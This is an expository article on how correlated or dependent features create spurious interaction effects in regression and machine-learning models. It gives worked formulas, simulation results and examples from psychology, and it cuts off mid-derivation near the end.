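# Spurious feature interactions caused by correlated and dependent inputs

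## Interactions in a model, in the data and in the process behind them

A feature is a measured quantity that helps to explain or predict an outcome, such as the floor area of a house when the outcome is its price. Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Analysts look for interactions because considering each feature's effect separately can be misleading. For example, a car's age may raise the rate of insurance claims for one brand but hardly affect it for another. When features carry information about each other, as they usually do outside a designed experiment, analysts can find an interaction that does not exist in the process behind the data, even with a large sample and an accurate model.

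### What counts as an interaction

Molnar's online textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* uses a model that predicts house prices from size and location. The table gives two versions of the model's predictions.

| Location | Size | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |

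Without interaction, every price is the sum of a 150,000 base, 100,000 if the house is big, and 50,000 if the location is good. With interaction, extra size is worth 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one. The difference between these two amounts, (400,000 − 200,000) − (250,000 − 150,000) = 100,000, measures the interaction. It is always zero in an additive table, where each entry is a sum of separate effects.

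A main effect is the part of a function that depends on one feature alone, and it may be curved. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a small table. With the second feature at 0, the outcome falls from 100 to 90 to 70 as the first feature goes from 1 to 2 to 3, so the second drop is twice as large as the first. Raising the second feature from 0 to 1 adds 20 in every row, so the table is additive even though the first feature's effect is curved. If the last cell rises from 90 to 130, the second feature adds 60 in that row and 20 in the others, and no sum of separate effects can produce the table.

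For numeric features the same idea takes the form of a mixed derivative, the rate at which the effect of one feature changes as the other moves. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, say that a function $F$ has an interaction between $x_j$ and $x_k$ when

$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 F(x)}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right)^2\right] > 0,$$

where the average runs over the distribution of the features. If there is no interaction, the function splits into two parts that each omit one of the features:

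$$F(x) = f_{\setminus j}(x_{\setminus j}) + f_{\setminus k}(x_{\setminus k}).$$

Here $x_{\setminus j}$ stands for all features except $x_j$. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives the example $\sin(x_1+x_2)+x_1x_3$. This function has interactions between $x_1$ and $x_2$ and between $x_1$ and $x_3$, but none between $x_2$ and $x_3$, because neither term includes both.

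### Interaction is not dependence

Some authors also use the word "interaction" for correlation between variables, but Sorokina and colleagues stress in a footnote that the two concepts are unrelated. An interaction is a property of the function that turns features into an outcome, while dependence describes how the features occur together, regardless of the outcome. In a town where big houses cluster in good locations, size and location are dependent whichever of the two price columns applies.

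Correlation measures only linear dependence. If $x$ is symmetric around zero and $z = x^2$, the correlation between them is zero although $x$ determines $z$ completely. Matuschek and Kliegl (2015) warn about this difference between correlation and dependence in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*. Small correlations in a data set therefore do not rule out the problems that dependence causes.

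Feature dependence and interactions can also offset each other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, compare two processes with normally distributed features of variance 1. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ with independent features in the first process, and $x_1 + x_2 + \sqrt{6}\,x_1x_2$ with a feature correlation of 0.5 in the second. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variance of the outcome and the pair explains all of it. In the second process, the overlap between the features exactly cancels the contribution of the interaction, so the two processes look the same to anyone who measures only predictive power. Besides hiding an interaction, as it does here, dependence can make one appear where there is none.

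### Three levels

An interaction is a property of a function, and a data analysis involves three functions. The generating process produces the outcome from all its causes, including unmeasured ones. The regression function gives the average outcome for given values of the measured features, and a predictive model is meant to approximate it. The fitted model is the function that a learning algorithm returns, and an analyst can evaluate it at any input, even an unrealistic one.

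Suppose a patient's risk grows with the square of the difference between their true body temperature and normal. A clinic doesn't know the true temperature but has two imprecise thermometer readings. Neither reading affects the risk, so the readings do not interact in the process. If temperatures and errors are normally distributed, however, the best estimate of the true temperature is a weighted average of the two readings and the typical patient's temperature. Squaring that estimate produces a term containing the product of the readings, so they do interact in the regression function, which gives the expected risk for each pair of readings. If the clinic fits a model that can only add up separate effects, the readings do not interact in that model.

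An experiment by Gao and Sun shows that a fitted model can contain interactions that are absent from the regression function. Their outcome depended on the product of two features, with some small main effects, and they added a noisy copy of each feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the original and no effect of its own. They then ran LENS, their method for selecting interactions, which trains two models on separate data and keeps the interactions that both models share. With XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, LENS returned the true pair in 19 of 20 runs together with two proxy pairs, each made up of a feature and a copy. The proxy interactions were about a seventh as strong as the true one, and they were present in the fitted trees even though the process that generated the data had none. With a neural network, LENS returned the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs,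 so the networks usually had no proxy interactions at a strength that LENS counts.

Fitted models can show small spurious interactions even when the features are independent. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tests Oh's interaction measure on known functions and on models fitted to noisy samples from them. For one additive function with independent features, the largest score for any pair was zero on the true function. On the fitted models it was 0.069 standard deviations of the output for a random forest, 0.053 for XGBoost and 0.023 for a neural network. These small scores come from ordinary fitting error, which differs from one sample to the next, so replication guards against them. Gao and Sun's proxies are a bigger problem because they came back when the same algorithm was trained on fresh data, and replication gives little protection against an error that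 the dependence causes every time.

An interaction is spurious relative to a claim if it is absent from the level the claim is about, whether that is the model, the data or the process behind them. Gao and Sun are explicit about this. Their test counts an interaction as real if the algorithm learns it again from independent data, but their simulations count the same interaction as false if the function that generated the data lacks it.

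### Additivity on the support

The support of a data distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. Suppose that the town has no small houses in good locations, so only three of the four prices with interaction remain: 150,000, 250,000 and 400,000. An additive rule fits these exactly, with 100,000 for size and 150,000 for location, so the prices are additive on this support although the full table is not. The rule differs from the original table only for a small house in a good location, which it prices at 300,000 instead of 200,000. Since the town has no such houses, its sales can't show which price is right.

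Exact dependence between numeric features can make an interaction indistinguishable from a main effect at every input that can occur. If $x$ always equals $z$, then $xz$, the standard example of an interaction, agrees with $x^2$, a curved main effect, on all such inputs. The mixed derivative is 1 for $xz$ and 0 for $x^2$, but this difference depends on inputs off the line $x = z$, where there are no data. No sample, however large, can settle which function is right or which feature has the curved effect, since $z^2$ fits just as well. König and colleagues prove that the separate parts of an additive function are unique, up to a constant, under conditions that include a positive probability for every combination of values (or, for continuous features, a positive density everywhere). Exact dependence violates that requirement.

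A milder ambiguity remains even when every combination of input values occurs. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that effects can move between the main effects and the interaction without changing any prediction. The function $(x-1)(z-1)$ equals $xz - x - z + 1$, so it has no separate main effects when written the first way and two when written the second. Rewriting a function like this changes the apparent size of its parts, but it cannot remove the interaction unless some combinations of input values never occur.

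Near dependence is different in principle and often similar in practice. The identity

$$xz = \tfrac12\left(x^2 + z^2\right) - \tfrac12\,(x-z)^2$$

shows why. The first term on the right is additive, so whatever distinguishes the product from a pair of curves sits in the squared gap between the features. If $x$ and $z$ are nearly equal, the gap is nearly zero for most observations. For normal features, one observation in twenty, those with the widest gaps, supplies more than half of the variance of that squared term.

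A formula that König and colleagues derive puts numbers on the loss. For normal features with variance 1 and correlation $\beta$, the best additive approximation to $xz$ leaves a remainder with variance

$$\frac{(1-\beta^2)^2}{1+\beta^2}$$

(a simplified form of their expression). The remainder is 1 when the features are uncorrelated, 0.45 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.02 at 0.9 and 0.0002 at 0.99. An analyst who lets both main effects take any shape therefore needs about 50 times as many observations at a correlation of 0.9, and about 5,000 times as many at 0.99, to estimate the coefficient of the product as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

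Matuschek and Kliegl argue that when features are dependent, data alone cannot distinguish an interaction from a curved main effect, and that only experimental control of the features can. This is right for exact dependence but seems too strong in principle for near dependence. Four attainable inputs at the corners of a small rectangle are enough to distinguish the product of the features from every additive function, by the same difference of differences as in the house prices, and a large enough sample will contain observations close to all four. Their conclusion holds up better in practice, where few observations are informative and the analyst has usually fixed the shape of the main effects beforehand. Even a perfect answer would concern only the regression function, so the clinic with two thermometers would still find an interaction that the process lacks, however many records it collected.

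### Which level a question needs

Someone who audits a model needs the fitted model. If a bank's scoring program weighs debt more heavily for young applicants, that interaction affects its decisions whether or not it reflects anything about borrowers. Someone who wants predictions needs the regression function, but only on the support of the inputs. A model that uses $xz$ where $x^2$ would do loses nothing as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it may fail badly once $x$ and $z$ become less closely related. Someone who wants to learn about the world needs the generating process, which is the hardest of the three to determine. Freiesleben and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that conclusions about a phenomenon can legitimately be drawn directly from the elements of a model, such as regression coefficients, only if each element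 represents an element of the phenomenon and the model predicts well. Machine-learning models do not generally meet the first condition.

Research on feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of a prediction, has been divided over a closely related choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither aim is right in general, and they show different choices working better in credit risk and biological discovery. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes how a prediction changes when someone forces a feature to a new value from how the expected prediction changes when someone only observes the feature's value. The two changes are the same only when the features are independent. When features are dependent, an analyst has to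 decide which change to measure before choosing a method.

The scale of the outcome can also cause misleading interactions, even when the inputs are independent. In a simulation in Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), an interaction disappears once the analyst takes the logarithm of the outcome. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call such interactions removable in *Interpretation of interaction*.

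Dependence between features can affect interactions in five ways. First, a product of correlated features can stand in for a curved effect that the analyst left out of a regression. Second, a flexible learning algorithm can build in an unnecessary interaction even when it could have represented the curve directly. Friedman and Popescu had this in mind when they warned about collinearity (strong correlation among the features) in training data. Third, a detection method can evaluate the model at combinations of values that never occur. Methods based on partial dependence do this when they set some features to chosen values and leave the others as they were. Fourth, if interaction is defined in terms of the input distribution, the interactions can change when that distribution changes, even though the function stays the same. Fifth, an unmeasured cause can make its proxies interact in the regression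 function itself, as the two thermometer readings do.

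## How a product of correlated features imitates a curved effect

The usual regression test for an interaction between two numeric features adds their product to a linear model:

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z + \beta_3\,xz.$$

In this model, raising $x$ by one unit changes the prediction by $\beta_1 + \beta_3 z$, so the effect of $x$ depends on $z$ unless $\beta_3$ is zero. The model's other terms are linear. If the true effect of $x$ is curved and $x$ correlates with $z$, only the product can fit part of the curve, so its coefficient moves away from zero.

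### The substitution

Matuschek and Kliegl explain this artifact by writing $z$ in terms of $x$. Let $z = wx + vu$, where $u$ is an unmeasured variable with mean zero that is independent of $x$. Then

$$xz = w x^2 + v\,xu,$$

so the product contains $w$ times the square of $x$. Now let the outcome be $x^2$ plus noise, which means that $z$ plays no part in the process. Inserting the expression for $z$ into the regression gives

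$$\beta_0 + (\beta_1 + \beta_2 w)\,x + \beta_3 w\,x^2 + \beta_3 v\,xu + \beta_2 v\,u.$$

With $\beta_3 = 1/w$ the model would reproduce $x^2$ exactly, but it would also contain the term $(v/w)\,xu$, which has nothing to do with the outcome. With $\beta_3 = 0$ it would avoid that term and miss the curve altogether. Least squares, which minimises the squared prediction errors, gives a value in between. If the distribution of $x$ is symmetric around zero, that value in a very large sample is

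$$\beta_3 = \frac{w\,\mathrm{Var}(x^2)}{w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x^2) + v^2\,\mathrm{Var}(xu)},$$

which is zero only if $w$ is zero.

More data make the problem worse because the coefficient stays about the same while its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) shrinks. The t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, therefore grows in magnitude. Analysts conventionally call a coefficient significant when its t-value is above about 2 or below about −2. In *Interacting With Curves* (2024), Simonsohn reports that the false-positive rate for an interaction can reach 100% in realistic situations when the model assumes linear effects.

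Simonsohn's post *Dear Political Scientists: Don't Bin, GAM Instead* (2024), on the blog Data Colada, describes the artifact as a case of omitted-variable bias. A regression of drownings on ice-cream consumption finds an association if it leaves out temperature, because temperature affects both. Here the omitted variable is $x \cdot x$, and $x \cdot z$ correlates with it because $z$ correlates with $x$. The true regression function is $x^2$, which is additive, so the interaction exists only in the fitted model, and only because the analyst did not include a term for a curved effect of $x$.

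### Why same-sign pairs go with large values

Matuschek and Kliegl illustrate the problem with 5,000 artificial observations. They draw $x$ and $u$ independently and uniformly between −1 and 1 and set $z$ to the average of the two, so $x$ and $z$ have a correlation of about 0.70. The outcome is $x^2$ plus normal noise with variance 1. The regression gives coefficients close to zero for $x$ and $z$ and a product coefficient of 0.955, with a t-value of 15.02. The formula above gives 0.889 for an unlimited sample, about one standard error below their estimate. The curved effect is modest, accounting for only about 8% of the variance of the outcome, with noise accounting for the rest.

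The signs of $x$ and $z$ explain the coefficient. Since $z$ is the average of $x$ and $u$, it has the opposite sign to $x$ only if $u$ has the opposite sign to $x$ and is larger in magnitude. This happens in 45% of cases when $x$ is 0.1, and in 5% when $x$ is 0.9. So $x$ tends to be farther from zero, and the outcome higher, when $x$ and $z$ have the same sign than when their signs differ. The product is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ, so it is positively correlated with the outcome even though $z$ has no effect.

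The same thing happens if an analyst splits both features at zero and compares the four groups. The expected average outcomes in this set-up are as follows.

| | $z$ negative | $z$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ negative | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| $x$ positive | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Going from negative to positive $x$ lowers the average by 0.22 in the first column and raises it by 0.22 in the second. The difference between these changes is 0.44, and the table looks like a clear crossover interaction. When Matuschek and Kliegl ran an analysis of variance on the four groups in their sample, the interaction had an F-value of 69, and the two main effects had F-values below 0.5. Values above about 4 are significant.

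### The size of the artifact for normal features

For normally distributed features the artifact has a simple formula. Let $x$ and $z$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The averages needed are

$$E[x^2]=1,\quad E[x^4]=3,\quad E[xz]=r,\quad E[x^3z]=3r,\quad E[x^2z^2]=1+2r^2,$$

and from these

$$\mathrm{Var}(x^2)=3-1=2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(xz)=1+2r^2-r^2=1+r^2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x^2,xz)=3r-r=2r.$$

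Averages of an odd number of factors, such as $E[x^2z]$, are zero. Neither $x^2$ nor $xz$ therefore correlates with $x$ or $z$, and the linear terms drop out of the calculation. If the outcome is $x^2$, the product coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance of the product:

$$\beta_3 = \frac{2r}{1+r^2}.$$

The share of the variance of $x^2$ that the product explains is the squared correlation between them:

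$$\frac{(2r)^2}{2\,(1+r^2)} = \frac{2r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

| Correlation $r$ | Product coefficient | Share of the variance of $x^2$ explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 90% |

*A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves the same regression for the outcome $x^2 - 0.5x$ and a correlation of 0.5. The fitted equation is $0.6 - 0.5x + 0.8xz$. The coefficient on $x$ matches the true linear effect, the coefficient on $z$ alone is zero, and the product coefficient of 0.8 matches the formula.

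Even weak correlations can make the product statistically significant in samples of ordinary size. With a correlation of 0.2 and noise of variance 1, the expected t-value for the product is about 2.3 with 100 observations and 7.4 with 1,000.

The shapes of $xz$ and $x^2$ show why the product matches the square better as the correlation rises. *To interact or not to interact*, a 2025 article on interactions in linear regression, points out that adding a product turns the flat regression plane into a curved surface, although every slice at a fixed value of $z$ is still a straight line. The product equals $x^2$ along the diagonal $x = z$, but $-x^2$ along the diagonal $x = -z$. At a correlation of 0.9, the observations form a narrow cloud along the first diagonal, more than four times as long as it is wide, so few of them fall where the product is far from $x^2$.

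The model can predict very badly for those few. With a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome $x^2$, the fitted model is $0.6 + 0.8xz$. For $x = 2$ and $z = 2$, it predicts 3.8, close to the true value of 4. For $x = 2$ and $z = -1$, an unusual but possible pair, it predicts −1, although the true value is still 4.

The direction of the false interaction depends on the signs of the curvature and the correlation. If the outcome is $\alpha x^2 + \gamma z^2$, the product coefficient is $2r(\alpha+\gamma)/(1+r^2)$. Two upward curves therefore produce a larger false interaction than either would alone, while an upward and a downward curve of equal strength cancel. Suppose location in the town with the big houses is a numeric score, and each extra square metre adds less to the price than the one before, wherever the house stands. The curve bends downwards and the features correlate positively, so the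 product coefficient is negative. An analyst would conclude that extra space is worth less in good locations, when there are only diminishing returns to size.

### A curve in place of a true interaction

Matuschek and Kliegl point out that squared terms can also substitute for a product. If the outcome is $xz$ plus noise, it contains a $wx^2$ term, so a model with the squares of both features but no product will fit curved main effects that the process lacks.

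For normal features it is possible to work out how much of the product a sum of curves can reproduce. By symmetry, a natural candidate is $a x^2 + a z^2 + c$. It is the best choice if its error averages zero at every value of $x$ and at every value of $z$, because such an error is uncorrelated with every curve in either feature, and no curve could reduce it further. At a given $x$, the average of $xz$ is $rx^2$ and the average of $z^2$ is $r^2x^2 + 1 - r^2$. The condition is therefore

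$$a x^2 + a\,(r^2x^2 + 1 - r^2) + c = r x^2,$$

which holds for all $x$ when $a = r/(1+r^2)$ and $c = -a(1-r^2)$. The condition for $z$ is the same with the letters exchanged. The variance of the error is the variance of $xz$ minus its covariance with the two curves:

$$1 + r^2 - \frac{4r^2}{1+r^2} = \frac{(1-r^2)^2}{1+r^2}.$$

This is the remainder that König and colleagues derived. Dividing by the variance of $xz$, which is $1+r^2$, gives the share of the product that no sum of curves can reproduce:

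$$\left(\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}\right)^2.$$

Two parabolas can reproduce 64% of the variance of a true interaction between features with a correlation of 0.5, and 98.9% when the correlation is 0.9.

This share also determines how much precision the analyst loses by guarding against the artifact. Adding both squares to the regression removes the bias that a quadratic effect causes in the product coefficient, but leaves only the remainder for estimating that coefficient. For a given amount of noise, the variance of the estimate grows by the inverse of the share, a factor of 2.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 91 at 0.9. The factor of 91 is larger than the fiftyfold increase in sample size mentioned earlier because it is relative to a model without squares on the same correlated features, while the fiftyfold increase is relative to a study with uncorrelated features.

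With 1,000 observations, noise of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, adding the squared terms raises the standard error of the product coefficient from about 0.02 to 0.22. A true coefficient of 0.44 would then reach significance in only about half of all samples. Adding the squared terms may therefore make the estimate too imprecise to use, but it removes a bias that could otherwise make a precise estimate mostly reflect a curved effect.

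### Dependence without correlation

The substitution also works when the features are related nonlinearly. Let $m(x)$ be the average of $z$ at a given value of $x$. The average of the product at that value is $x\,m(x)$, which is the curve the product can imitate. This curve is quadratic if $m$ is a straight line and cubic if $m$ is quadratic.

Matuschek and Kliegl use $z = 4x^2 + u$, again with $x$ and $u$ uniform between −1 and 1. As in the earlier example with $z = x^2$, the correlation between the features is zero. The product, however, is

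$$xz = 4x^3 + xu,$$

and it contains a cubic term. They give $x$ a cubic effect on the outcome and fit a model with $x$, $x^2$ and the product, which has an average t-value of about 4.14 in simulated samples of 1,000. The squared term, which removes the artifact when the dependence is linear and the effect quadratic, does not remove it here.

A false interaction appears only if the shape of the dependence fits the shape of the missing curve. The same $z$ contains $4x^2$, so if the effect of $x$ were quadratic, a model without squares would have a false main effect of $z$ and no false interaction. If the average of $z$ is the same at every value of $x$, no curve in $x$ can produce a product coefficient in a large sample, even if the spread of $z$ changes with $x$. Randomly assigning one feature guarantees this because it makes the two features independent.

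### Why centring does not help

Analysts often centre features, subtracting the mean from each, before they multiply them. Matuschek and Kliegl stress that the artifact is separate from the familiar problems of scaling and centring, and the algebra bears them out. For any constants $a$ and $b$,

$$(x-a)(z-b) = xz - bx - az + ab.$$

Centring $x$ and $z$ before multiplying them does not remove the artifact, because it changes the product only by a constant and multiples of $x$ and $z$, which the model already contains. The fitted predictions, the product coefficient and its t-value all stay the same. The features in the examples above already have a mean of zero, and they still show the full artifact.

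Centring does change the other coefficients. Suppose that both features have a mean of 10, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the outcome is $(x-10)^2$. The regression on the raw features is

$$80.6 - 8x - 8z + 0.8xz,$$

and the product has a correlation of 0.86 with $x$. After centring, that correlation is zero and so are the coefficients of $x$ and $z$, but the product coefficient is still 0.8. The regression looks much healthier, and the false interaction has not changed at all.

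Another transformation, residualising, replaces $z$ with the part $\tilde z$ that a regression on $x$ leaves unexplained. Matuschek and Kliegl warn that a regression with linear and quadratic terms removes only linear and quadratic dependence. Residualising has another weakness even when the features are normal and their dependence is purely linear. It stops a curve in $x$ from producing a product coefficient, because $\tilde z$ is then independent of $x$. But if the curved effect belongs to $z$, the outcome in terms of the new features is

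$$z^2 = (rx + \tilde z)^2 = r^2x^2 + 2r\,x\tilde z + \tilde z^2.$$

If $z$ is residualised on the other feature, $z^2$ contains a product of that feature and the residual, with coefficient $2r$, which is 1 at a correlation of 0.5. This product explains 37.5% of the variance of $z^2$, only slightly less than the 40% explained without residualising. Residualising is therefore useful only to an analyst who already knows which feature has the curved effect.

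### What the product coefficient measures

Hainmueller and colleagues dispute that the interaction in such examples is spurious. They were replying to Simonsohn, who had used such an example to criticize methods that three of them proposed in 2019. For the outcome $x^2 - 0.5x$, the slope of the curve at $x$ is $2x - 0.5$. With a correlation of 0.5, cases with a given $z$ have an average $x$ of $0.5z$, so their average slope is $z - 0.5$. Cases with a high $z$ have a steeper slope on average because they tend to have a high $x$, where the curve is steeper. Hainmueller and colleagues call this average the conditional marginal effect, and they do not consider a finding that it rises with $z$ to be false.

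They are right about the quantity they define, but that quantity is not a departure from additivity. For any single case, changing $z$ while $x$ stays fixed does not change the effect of $x$. They accept this distinction and use a separate term, causal moderation, for the influence of $z$ on the effect of $x$.

Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, argues that both quantities are legitimate and answer different questions. In his simulated example, extreme temperatures cause health problems at an increasing rate, and poorer people are more exposed to them. At equal exposure, a further increase harms rich and poor equally. A general rise in temperature would still harm the poor more, because they are already more exposed. The first comparison tests whether the rich are better able to shelter, while the second is the one needed to plan for a hotter climate. Serrano-Serrat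 proves that the two comparisons agree if the effects are linear or the exposure has the same distribution in both groups. They generally differ when the effects are curved and the features are dependent.

When effects are curved, a model with linear effects and a product does not reliably estimate either the true interaction or how the average slope of $x$ changes with $z$. For standard normal features with correlation $r$ and the outcome $x^2$, the true interaction is zero, and the average slope of $x$ rises by $2r$ for each unit of $z$. The product coefficient is $2r/(1+r^2)$. At a correlation of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.8 while the average slope rises by 1, and at 0.9, the coefficient is 0.994 while the average slope rises by 1.8. Hainmueller and colleagues also conclude that the linear model is biased for the effect they want to estimate, so both sides agree that this regression is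 unreliable, although they disagree about which quantity it should estimate.

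## Telling a curve from an interaction in regression studies

Psychologists have discussed this artifact for decades, and Lubinski and Humphreys gave an influential example in 1990 with data from Project Talent, a study of American youth. They predicted advanced mathematics scores from mathematical reasoning and spatial ability, and found that adding the product of the two abilities improved the prediction. They then considered the squares of both abilities alongside the product, and first added whichever term most improved the fit. In seven of eight samples, that term was the square of mathematical ability, and the product then explained almost no further variance. They concluded that the interaction was spurious and advised researchers to check for curves whenever they test an interaction.

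Shepperd (1991), in *Cautions in Assessing Spurious "Moderator Effects"*, agreed about these data but objected to the general advice. He pointed out that nonlinear effects "can be spurious as well", so a squared term that fits better does not by itself prove the interaction false. The effects in Project Talent were also small. The squared term added at most about 3.4% to the explained variance, and the product term added at most 3.8% when the model had no squared terms. Shepperd also worried that every extra term an analyst tries adds another chance of a false positive, so he recommended a stricter significance level for any effect that theory had not predicted.

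Extra tests are a concern when the analyst might report any of several terms as the finding. They are less of a concern when the squares are only controls and the analyst tests only the product. Shepperd also thought false interactions were a minor problem when features are weakly correlated, but that is true only in small samples. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2, the false interaction had an expected t-value of 7.4 with 1,000 observations.

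He suggested computing variance inflation factors when features are strongly correlated. These factors measure how much the correlations among a regression's terms increase the uncertainty of each coefficient, but they cannot reveal a missing curve. If the features are normal and centred, their product is uncorrelated with both of them, so its inflation factor in a model without squares is 1, the lowest possible value, however large the spurious interaction is.

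### Squared terms as controls

Cortina proposed in 1993 that both features' squares should enter the regression first and that the product should count as an interaction only if it still improves the fit. Ganzach (1997), in *Misleading Interaction and Curvilinear Terms*, supports this order. He argues that psychological theories usually predict that an outcome rises with a feature, but seldom that it rises in a straight line. Measurement scales can also stretch or compress the quantity they measure, which bends a straight relationship. And social scientists look for interactions much more often than for curves.

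Ganzach also shows that leaving out the squares can reverse the sign of a real interaction, as well as create a spurious one. In his simulations the outcome is $x + z + x^2 + z^2 - b\,xz$ plus noise, so the true interaction is negative, and the fitted model includes the product but not the squares. The table shows how often the product coefficient was significantly positive across 500 samples of 1,000 observations each.

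| True product coefficient | Correlation 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −1.0 | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| −2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula for normal features explains the pattern. Omitting two squares with coefficients of 1 adds $4r/(1+r^2)$ to the product coefficient. This amount is 0.40, 1.10, 1.60 and 1.88 at these four correlations, and the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign whenever it exceeds the magnitude of the true interaction.

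If the two amounts nearly cancel, the interaction is hard to detect. Ganzach simulated $x + z + x^2 + z^2 - 2xz$ with much more noise and a correlation of 0.7. The product was significant in 3% of samples when the model left out the squares, and the squares were significant in 1% when it left out the product. With all three terms in the model, the product was significant in 96% of samples and the squares in 87%. The three terms add up to $(x-z)^2$, a shape that none of them describes alone.

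Adding the squared terms also reduces precision. Ganzach reports that the loss of power is rather small in a typical psychological study, with 200 participants, a correlation of 0.3 and an interaction that explains 3% of the variance. At that correlation, the squared terms increase the standard error of the product coefficient by only about a fifth.

Adding the squares of two features fully removes a spurious interaction between them only if the regression has no other fault. It does not correct for noisy measurement or for the curved effect of another feature. Suppose that $w$, $x$ and $z$ are normal with variance 1, that each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and that the outcome is $w^2$. An analyst studying $x$ and $z$ includes their squares and their product, and adds $w$ as a linear control. The average of $w^2$ for given $x$ and $z$ is $(x+z)^2/9$ plus a constant, so the product coefficient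 is 2/9, or about 0.22, although neither $x$ nor $z$ affects the outcome. Adding $w^2$ to the regression reduces this coefficient to zero. Control variables therefore need squares too if their effects may be curved.

### Parents' schooling and children's expectations

Ganzach's main example comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which in 1979 asked young Americans how many years of education they expected to complete. He used the 7,748 respondents who had lived with both parents at age 14 and whose records included both parents' schooling. The mother's and father's years of schooling had a correlation of 0.67. Ganzach expected the better-educated parent to have more influence, so a second well-educated parent would add less than the first and the interaction would be negative.

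Matuschek and Kliegl repeated his two regressions and added a third analysis, in which smooth curves of any shape replace the squares.

| Main effects | Product coefficient | t-value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.017 | 11.8 | 19.7% |
| Linear and squared | −0.012 | −3.80 | 20.8% |
| Smooth curves, product tested afterwards | −0.002 | −1.53 | 21.4% (curves alone) |

The first two rows have opposite practical meanings. In the first model, an extra year of the father's schooling adds about 0.23 years to the child's expectation if the mother has four years more schooling than average, and 0.09 years if she has four years less. In the second model, for a father with average schooling, it adds 0.12 years if the mother has four years more than average and 0.22 years if she has four years less.

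The product coefficient changes from the first row to the second by about the expected size of the artifact. The squares have coefficients of 0.018 for mothers and 0.014 for fathers. For normally distributed features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.67, omitting these squares would add about 0.030 to the product coefficient, turning −0.012 into 0.018, close to the 0.017 in the first regression. Years of schooling are not normally distributed, so the match is partly luck, but there is little doubt that the positive interaction comes from omitting the squares.

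But the squared terms may not have the right shape. Ganzach notes that expectations rise only slightly with parents' schooling below 12 years and much more steeply above it. A parabola curves evenly, so it cannot match this bend. Matuschek and Kliegl's smooth curves without an interaction fit better than the squared terms with one, so the squared terms did not capture all the curvature in the second regression, and the product term may have captured the rest.

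### Fitting smooth curves before the product

The smooth curves in the third analysis are splines. For a single feature, a spline is the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\,dx.$$

The first term measures how badly the curve fits the data, and the second measures how much the curve bends. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the software estimates it from the data, so a larger sample allows a more detailed curve.

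Matuschek and Kliegl do not fit the splines and the product together. The penalty on bending applies to the splines but not to the product, so a joint fit would slightly favour the product as a way of describing a curve. They work in two steps instead, fitting an additive model first and then regressing its residuals (the outcomes minus the model's predictions) on the product:

$$y = s_x(x) + s_z(z) + e, \qquad e = a\,xz + e'.$$

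They compared this procedure with ordinary regressions in seven simulations, each with 100 samples of 1,000 observations. The first five used $z = x/3 + 2u/3$, where $x$ and $u$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so $x$ and $z$ have a correlation of about 0.45. The last two used the dependent but uncorrelated features from the earlier cubic example, $z = 4x^2 + u$.

| | Outcome (plus noise) | Features | Main effects in the model | Average t-value of the product |
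|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^2$ | correlated | linear | 3.84 |
| 2 | $x^2$ | correlated | $x$ and $x^2$ | 0.10 |
| 3 | $x^2$ | correlated | splines, two steps | 0.12 |
| 4 | $xz$ | correlated | splines, two steps | 3.46 |
| 5 | $x^3$ | correlated | $x$ and $x^2$ | −0.07 |
| 6 | $x^3$ | $z = 4x^2+u$ | $x$ and $x^2$ | 4.14 |
| 7 | $x^3$ | $z = 4x^2+u$ | splines, two steps | 0.34 |

In simulation 5 the model lacks a cubic term, but this does not create a false interaction because the product of linearly related features has no cubic part. Simulation 6 is the earlier cubic example. In simulation 7 splines remove the false interaction seen in simulation 6, and the analyst does not need to know the shape of the curve or of the dependence. The t-values are averages, so they show that the splines remove nearly all of the bias but not how often the test gives a false positive.

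Simulation 4 is the only one with a true interaction. Its coefficient is 1, but the average estimate is about 0.45. Matuschek and Kliegl explain that the splines absorb part of the interaction, which reduces the power to detect it. The size of the loss follows from the two steps. Split the product into the part $A$ that a sum of curves can reproduce and the remainder $R$. If the true coefficient is $c$, the first step removes $cA$ and leaves $cR$ plus noise. The second step regresses this on the whole product, which gives

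$$a = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(xz)}.$$

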